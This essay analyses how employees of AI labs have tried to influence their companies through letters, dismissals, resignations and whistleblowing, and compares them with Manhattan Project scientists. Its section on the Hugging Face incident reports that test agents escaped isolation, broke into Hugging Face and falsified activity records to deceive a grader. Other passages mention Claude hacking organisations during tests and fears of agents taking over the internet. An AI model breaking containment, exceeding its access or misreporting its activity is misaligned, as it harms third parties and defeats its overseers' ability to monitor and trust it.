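On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in "Pacing the Frontier" to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They made no demands of their employers. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but weren't asking anyone to do so yet.

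Dario Amodei signed the letter, along with the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety also signed. Because Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, it is weak evidence of what staff can get from an unwilling company. It was closer to the conference statements and open letters of outside advocates, except that its signers were building the systems.

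The letter may still have changed what people at the labs felt able to say. An engineer who argues for slower development looks less disloyal if her chief scientist has publicly asked for the means to do it. In September Amodei and Altman both called for pacing the frontier, a phrase from the letter. But Amodei had signed the letter in July, and between then and September METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. The September calls probably took their wording from the letter but were urgent mostly because of these incidents.

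### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

In her 2 October report, Curi described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence inside the leading labs. Part of her evidence concerns OpenAI, where researchers and other employees told her they had helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had resisted regulation and candidates who favoured it, but it recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits.

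She also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, which some researchers had openly criticised.

The bills and the abandoned donation are much better established than the reasons for them. The employees who claimed credit are unnamed and may overestimate their own influence. An unnamed OpenAI investor supported their account, saying that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration went further and complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. That source disliked the result and had no obvious reason to flatter the staff, but was also anonymous and may have known little about OpenAI's internal discussions. Curi reports that the donation was criticised and cancelled but gives no explanation from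 Brockman.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly the technology is advancing. People close to the companies, also unnamed, said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable after the security incidents and a political backlash, so they were trying to shape the rules in their favour.

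These explanations are compatible, because a company that expects regulation anyway gives up little by supporting a bill its researchers like. Staff pressure probably had the most effect on the choice and timing of particular concessions, such as the late decision on the California bill. Stronger evidence would be a case where OpenAI supported a bill because of its staff even though the politics favoured opposing it.

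Quieter warnings seem to have achieved less. Five people told reporters that OpenAI employees had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that some employees thought their leaders cared more about keeping up with competitors. One unnamed source for NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

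Months before that attack, two employees had also warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress repeated this account from the New York Times. If the account is accurate, the two employees knew about the problem and could raise it with executives, but still didn't get the testing slowed.

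### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, and Wang was a co-author. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

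Over the summer, Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to promise not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal along these lines. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one in August. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt before sending him a version without company secrets. Korbak worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. METR had contracted Greenblatt for the same investigation, and Korbak talked to him on Slack and the messaging app Signal.

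On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

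OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They denied firing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping models monitorable.

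The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had communicated with an outside party through unapproved channels, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and that she told the executive as soon as she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source.

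An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. That leaves outsiders unsure what the main offence was. OpenAI has referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

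Balesni first said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He later wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. The public facts fit either explanation. OpenAI did have reason to worry about spies. On 13 October federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak that he said was a harmless brainstorming document.

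The dismissals can frighten other employees whatever the motive was. In their open letter to OpenAI, the three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The three have an interest in saying so, but an employee who reads both accounts still can't tell exactly which conversations with outsiders are safe.

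This could make embedded evaluators less useful, because they rely on staff to tell them where to look. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three dismissed researchers considered the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. He agreed that the access fell well short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI was allowing it at all.

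The firings led twenty House Democrats to ask Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire whistleblowers and to keep his most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. But the three researchers had far less power than the staff did in 2023, when nearly everyone was threatening to leave at once, because OpenAI could keep training models without the three of them.

### Staff who don't want the models released

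Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profits ahead of safety.

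Mills had more than two dozen sources but named none of them. She described them as familiar with the internal debates, so some may not work at the two companies. The companies employ thousands of people, and nobody has published a survey of what they think. The report is good evidence that a serious argument is going on, but it doesn't reliably show which side has more support.

OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic cited its delay of a pre-training run and said it might hold back even when that was costly. It also rightly said of the demand that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. So employees who prevent a release may protect the public from misuse without slowing development, and outsiders would know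 less about what the lab has.

Six days later, the leaders of both companies called for stricter rules and cited their own pauses (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). The staff Axios quoted may have added some pressure, but both companies had made similar arguments in September, and Amodei's essay was long enough that he had probably started it before the Axios article came out.

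### Shares

Most employees of a frontier lab own part of it or expect to, which affects how much each form of protest costs them. Consider a hypothetical engineer who owns $4 million in shares and will receive another $6 million only if she stays three more years. If she resigns, she gives up the $6 million. If she stays and wins a delay that lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $500,000, a loss she could avoid by saying nothing.

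A stock-market listing can discourage researchers from leaving beforehand and make it easier for them to leave afterwards. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI has been planning to. Before a listing, employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, as OpenAI was doing when its board fired Altman. The engineer therefore has a strong reason to stay until the company has listed and any initial ban on selling has ended. She could then turn her $4 million into cash and would find it much easier to leave.

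Listing on a stock market also means managers have to worry about outside shareholders, who may sell when they hear that staff consider a product unsafe. This makes a public warning more expensive for the company. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning Mills's article came out, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which relayed a Yahoo Finance report. But that was a single morning of premarket trading, and prices move for many reasons. Managers who fear such a fall might fix the problem, or they might restrict which employees know about it.

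### When AI does the research

What Hassabis said in 2019 depended on a shortage of people. The labs are trying to end that shortage by automating research, and METR's estimate that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled by October suggests that they have made some progress. Automation directly threatens two of Belfield's conditions. A lab whose models can write code and run experiments may be able to continue with very few staff, and it needs fewer replacements for the people who leave.

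How much power researchers lose depends on what the models can do without them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who contribute equally, and 100 of them walk out. If people do all the work, the lab loses a tenth of its output. If AI systems do 60% of the work and carry on unsupervised, it loses 4%. But if each researcher directs AI agents that can't do anything useful without her, the lab still loses a tenth, and that tenth is worth more than before because the lab now produces more.

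So a few people could become more powerful for a while, especially those who decide which experiments get the computing power. Everyone else would probably lose leverage sooner. Managers would worry much less about a petition signed by hundreds of people if they needed only 50 of them, and those 50 would be easier to pay off or to choose for their loyalty.

Automation would also leave fewer people who could notice that something is wrong. Employees told executives about the weak monitoring at OpenAI, and employees were among those who described the unreleased models to Axios. An engineer who stays quiet now to use her influence later, as in Thomson's effectiveness trap, is assuming that the company will still need her then.

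## Does resigning and speaking out achieve more than staying?

An employee who has run out of influence inside a lab can still resign and say why. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, did this on 8 September 2026. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and Amodei had been moving toward this position since June, so he might have written much the same thing if Coxon had stayed.

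### Why people listen to someone who quits

People tend to believe a warning more if the speaker loses something by giving it. A chief executive who says AI is dangerous may be advertising how powerful his product is, and a campaigner may not know what the newest models can do. An employee who gives up a large salary to say the same thing has seen the models and has less reason to exaggerate. After resigning, she also no longer has to clear her opinions with a press office.

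People who resign and speak out can give up less than it seems. The Blaze's opinion piece *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argued that alarm about AI has become a route to celebrity and political influence. It also argued, fairly, that someone who has left should be able to say which decisions endangered people and what the evidence is.

Resigning has drawbacks for the cause as well as for the employee. She can no longer test the models or object in meetings, and what she knows goes out of date within months. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the ones most likely to complain. Suppose five members of a nine-person review group usually argue for delaying a release. If one resigns and the company replaces her with someone keener to ship, the publicity from her resignation may last a week,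 but the group will lean towards release on every later model.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company a few months earlier, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and only about 16 remained. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and not all of those who left did so in protest.

### Hinton's freedom to talk

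Geoffrey Hinton gave up little when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, had worked there for ten years and had sold it a company. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked there, and he hadn't signed the pause letter that March.

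Hinton made no great sacrifice by leaving Google, and people listened to him because of his standing. Within the month he had signed the one-sentence extinction statement, and he later became probably the best-known scientist warning about AI. Google kept developing its Gemini models, and there is no sign that it changed its plans because he left. Resigning still made sense for someone who wanted to warn the public, because he was near the end of his career and had little access left to lose, which is true of few employees.

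### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

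Leike's resignation gave outsiders a specific fact about OpenAI's public promise of computing power for his team. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups instead of supplying the computing power.

Eleven days after Leike's post, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee of its board, which at first included Sam Altman. This later became the independent committee whose chair testified that it had twice asked for models to be delayed. If the departures led to the committee, they achieved something lasting. But OpenAI announced in the same statement that it had begun training its next frontier model, and it may have wanted the committee for that reason anyway.

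Leike, who had been a senior voice for safety at OpenAI, joined Anthropic the same day to do similar research. The move replaced his access to OpenAI's models with access to a rival's, so his departure is a weaker test of influencing AI from outside the companies than it first appears.

### The agreement that Kokotajlo wouldn't sign

Kokotajlo won a clearer concession. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked him to promise in his exit papers not to criticise it, and he understood that he could lose shares he had already earned if he refused. He refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth.

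On 17 May, the day of Leike's post, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the promise lasted for life and that people who signed it couldn't even mention it. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. On 22 May Piper published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. A day later OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing most of them from the promise and wouldn't cancel anyone's shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

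This is the strongest case of a departure changing what a lab did. OpenAI reversed the practice within six days of Piper exposing it, and had shown no earlier sign of planning to. But the credit belongs to Kokotajlo for refusing, to whoever supplied the documents, and to Piper for making them public. OpenAI also gave up little, only a threat it said it had never carried out. The concession didn't change how the company trained or released a model, but it made later criticism easier.

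### A right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They explained that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

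California partly closed that gap with SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

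The law protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also covers only reports to officials and managers, so an employee who posts her concerns on X would need some other protection. For most people at a lab, it is still safer to resign before speaking publicly.

The Right to Warn letter was one of several influences on this law. The same state senator had included whistleblower protections in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin saw some signs that protections for AI staff could win the two-thirds majorities in Congress needed to override a presidential veto, though he was less sure of this than of tighter chip export controls.

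### Two resignations that changed little

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in the same week of February 2026. Hitzig explained her reasons in a *New York Times* essay about advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and she thought that using this record to sell advertisements would give the company reasons to influence them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI did not answer a request for comment from Scripps News.

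Sharma was more senior than Coxon, since he led Anthropic's research on safeguards. He published a letter saying that "the world is in peril", and wrote that it was hard to ensure an organisation's values really governed its actions. He gave no example that a journalist or regulator could follow up. Later that month Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sharma might have argued against this if he had stayed, but he probably could not have stopped it.

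### The summer before Coxon left

Seven months later, another Anthropic employee said something similar and people all over the world read it. The main events around his resignation were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic says it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing AI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier", with Amodei among the signatories |
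| 30 July | Anthropic says Claude had hacked three organisations during tests |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay and announces a delay |

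The Hugging Face attack began while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software weaknesses. The test used many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* described how the agents communicated through a shared software repository and together broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers. They also altered their activity records to deceive the automated grader. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*, the agents broke in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

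Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but staff at the labs took the attack very seriously. Nine people told the *New York Times*, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do, and that many of them agreed the industry was building AI too quickly. Some had publicly supported a slowdown well before September. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post of 8 August, calls for giving society time to adapt, and its writer regretted being on holiday while the "Pacing the Frontier" letter was collecting signatures.

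### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon hadn't called the safety work fake.

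Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his Anthropic shares to leave. Staff owned no shares until they had worked there for six months, and he left two months before that. He kept his OpenAI shares, which could be worth a great deal. According to *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard, he called them "blood money" at a Stanford event in November but said that he liked money, and a few days later, after people had mocked him for it, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. Leaving did cost him money, though at first less than some headlines implied.

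Coxon revealed very little. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* relayed his statement to Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He worried about where the competitive pressure would lead. His resignation was therefore closer to testimony about what people at the labs believe than to an exposure of wrongdoing.

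Coxon's confidentiality agreement limited him too. In November he pointed to a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors that showed pretraining efficiency rising ever faster, but with no numbers on the vertical axis. Coxon wished he could give the absolute figures but said he wouldn't break the agreement, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dismissed the chart as empty of content, and Coxon was not free to publish the figures that might have shown otherwise.

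### The group chat goes public

The resignation's best-documented effect was on other employees. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic worker wrote to colleagues in a message that the New York Times quoted. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also voiced their fears publicly that week. Employees at several companies urged their executives to pause.

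Coxon made it easier for these people to speak by going first, since many of them had already held the same views for months. Hubinger's answer shows how leaving and staying can support each other. Anthropic could have described Coxon as a junior employee of four months who had misunderstood the company, but that became much harder once the head of alignment science had agreed with him.

The same week, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which helps employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people to ask themselves whether to leave and, if they stayed, how to use their leverage.

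### Did he cause Amodei's essay?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier lab, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

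Anthropic's CEO didn't mention Coxon, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argued that he had repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed only on the remedy, since Anthropic wasn't promising to slow down alone. The shared diagnosis doesn't prove that one man influenced the other, because they worked at the same company and were reacting to the same events.

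Amodei had also said much of this earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and planned to help build the systems for it. A few days later, in an essay covered by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. The new claim in September was that companies must slow down now.

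The timing still suggests that Coxon had some effect. Amodei published long policy essays in June, September and November, over a period of about 173 days. A resignation on a random day in that period would have had about a 7% chance of being followed by an essay within four days. Coincidence is therefore fairly unlikely, but METR's report of 26 August could have prompted both the resignation and the essay. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quoted Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so Amodei evidently felt he had to respond.

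Altman's answer suggests a cause that predates Coxon's resignation. He said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, but Coxon had resigned only four days before. In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translated into Croatian, Coxon himself wrote that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible.

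Most likely, the incidents and the speed of progress changed Amodei's mind, and Coxon's resignation made him publish sooner and gave him a much larger audience. The effect of staff pressure is hard to separate from that of the resignation, because Coxon's colleagues had been complaining since July and his resignation made their complaints harder to ignore.

Dated drafts of the essay would help a great deal in judging Coxon's influence on it. If a draft from before 8 September already called for slowing down and promised embedded evaluators, Coxon changed little more than the publication date. It would also help to know when Anthropic first discussed that kind of access with METR, and whether executives raised the fear of further resignations when they decided to publish. Measuring the effect on the public would require a poll that had asked the same people about AI just before and just after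 the resignation.

### From agreement to action

The other chief executives agreed to less than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Musk added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

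Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounted that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. American critics thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from smaller competitors, or promoting it before its stock-market listing.

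Security incidents explain OpenAI's late-September pause better than a resignation from a rival company does. KTVU reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. If that is right, little-known employees who stayed helped stop a release.

By December Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run and moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

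Amodei still did much less than he recommended. Anthropic's own waiting period was 14 days (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026), while he suggested 60 to 90 days for legislation. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that even that was too fast (repeated in Common Dreams). Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the essay but wanted to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. The company had so far lobbied for only one federal bill, which was much weaker.

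Labs also continued to release new models, and Mowshowitz was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in early December. Coxon had wanted Anthropic to refuse to let AI build its own successors at all, and Amodei still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The companies had conceded a good deal since August, but very little compared with what Coxon had asked for. Most of the concessions came 12 weeks after he left, and an election, a stock-market listing and several more hacks had happened in between.

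### Why did this resignation get attention?

By 13 September, Coxon's posts had about 169 million views. paddo calculated that this was 28 times as many as Leike's posts had, which would put Leike's at about six million. Views are a poor measure of influence. Leike had disclosed a broken promise, and Kokotajlo, with a far smaller audience, got OpenAI to change its contracts.

Sharma also left Anthropic with a public warning about the state of the world. Coxon was less senior and had spent less time there, so rank can't explain why his warning had more effect. Coxon's message was much plainer, and his colleagues confirmed it. He also spoke after the Hugging Face attack, so readers could connect his warning with something that had already happened. Two cases can't show how much each of these factors mattered, but the attack was probably the most important.

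Bilal Chughtai's resignation suggests that being first matters too. He worked on safety at Google DeepMind and left shortly after Amodei's essay, citing the Hugging Face attack and calling for companies to slow down. He had more direct knowledge of safety research than Coxon and made a similar argument in the same month, but few people outside the field noticed. An employee who hopes to repeat Coxon's success will probably get a response closer to Chughtai's.

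### Leaving to do the work elsewhere

Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team around the time Coxon left Anthropic, and waited three weeks to announce it. He had enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He chose METR because he thought AI might cause serious harm within five years, and because nobody knew how to make systems safe enough to improve themselves. The Free Press Journal reported that he planned to study how misalignment arises during training, test whether existing safeguards are adequate, and examine whether the industry is on course to solve the problem.

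Engels gave up some access to unreleased models, but METR can negotiate to get part of it back. He can also keep producing evidence, whereas a person who resigns to give interviews can mostly offer only what she knew when she left. Coxon told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time, because slowing the companies down was now a political problem rather than a technical one. Both men's choices depend partly on how many years they think are left, as MIRI's did.

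Amodei's essay contains some evidence for the route Engels took. When Amodei described the agents that attacked Hugging Face, he linked to METR's investigation, and he named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every lab. Engels had joined too recently to have contributed much to that. But METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation for the investigation, and a company is more likely to cooperate when its staff and the public are already asking what went wrong.

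Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, an independent research group that became known for a detailed forecast of how AI might develop and has since published policy proposals. The simplest option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary legal ban on making frontier models more capable, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. An OpenAI employee could have written this privately for her managers but would have had trouble publishing it under her own name.

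## What happened when nuclear physicists and biologists faced the same choice?

It is too early to know what Jacob Coxon's resignation will lead to, but we know how some older cases turned out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. He left in December 1944, once it was clear that Germany wouldn't. Leo Szilard, who also worried about a nuclear arms race, stayed and objected from inside. Neither man changed what the American government did with the bomb in 1945.

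### The physicist who left

Four decades later, Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that at a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. When he asked to leave the project, its security staff produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the agents had invented conversations, and their chief conceded that the file was worthless. The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

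Colleagues who might have agreed with Rotblat therefore never heard his reasons for leaving, and the project tested its first bomb seven months after he sailed for Britain. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Others had also joined mainly because they feared Germany. The reason they most often gave Rotblat for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid of harming their careers.

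Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning. He helped organise a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, the Atom Train, and his work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Other Manhattan Project scientists also took part in Pugwash, so his resignation probably doesn't explain all of this, though leaving early presumably made him more credible.

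### A report in six copies

Szilard had helped start the project by working with Albert Einstein on a letter in 1939 to inform President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons might be possible. In 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, but failed to persuade him, according to La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*.

On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (date from National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, a physicist on the committee's scientific panel, briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory the next day, and a flurry of activity followed (*The Franck Report and Its Critics*). Seven scientists, led by the Nobel laureate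 James Franck and including Szilard, finished their reply on 11 June.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that America couldn't keep the bomb to itself, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and a country that large surely had uranium. The group expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

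They thought only an international agreement could prevent this race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust the United States. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They didn't rule out using it on Japan afterwards, with international approval and perhaps after an ultimatum. If an agreement looked unlikely, they preferred to delay even the demonstration so that the United States could extend its lead.

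The Interim Committee had made its decision ten days before Franck's group finished writing. It reconsidered on 21 June and kept to that decision, and the group couldn't appeal to anyone else. There were six copies of the report, and showing one to an unauthorised person was a crime. Franck and colleagues cited polls in which Americans disapproved of using poison gas even to win the war sooner. They thought the public might feel the same way about the bomb, but nobody was allowed to ask. A military censor toned down a sentence that warned against leaving the decision to military tacticians, and blotted out another.

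The group also had little to bargain with. The Chicago laboratory had largely solved its main problems, as CERN Courier explained, so its scientists had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos. But for the same reason, the army would have lost little if the Chicago scientists had stopped work.

Scientists also disagreed among themselves. On 16 June Compton's panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, reported that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. A politician who wanted to use the bomb could therefore cite scientists as eminent as Franck. In July about 70 project scientists signed a petition that Szilard had organised, but it also failed.

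### Advice that presidents could ignore

After the war, scientists who disagreed with the government could usually go to the public. The physicists von Hippel and Primack (1972) compared "insiders," who advised the executive branch, with "outsiders," who took an issue to the public or Congress, although the same person could do both. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) reports that officials ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice in every controversy it covers, and that what scientists did in public had far more influence on the outcome.

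One of their cases was the supersonic transport (SST), a faster-than-sound airliner that the American government began funding in 1963. An aircraft flying that fast produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud boom along the whole supersonic part of its route. President Kennedy had listed three dangers that might justify stopping the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and booms that disturbed the public too much. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the same book, describes how all three had come about by 1969. The planned aircraft had grown to more than twice its original weight, which made the boom worse.

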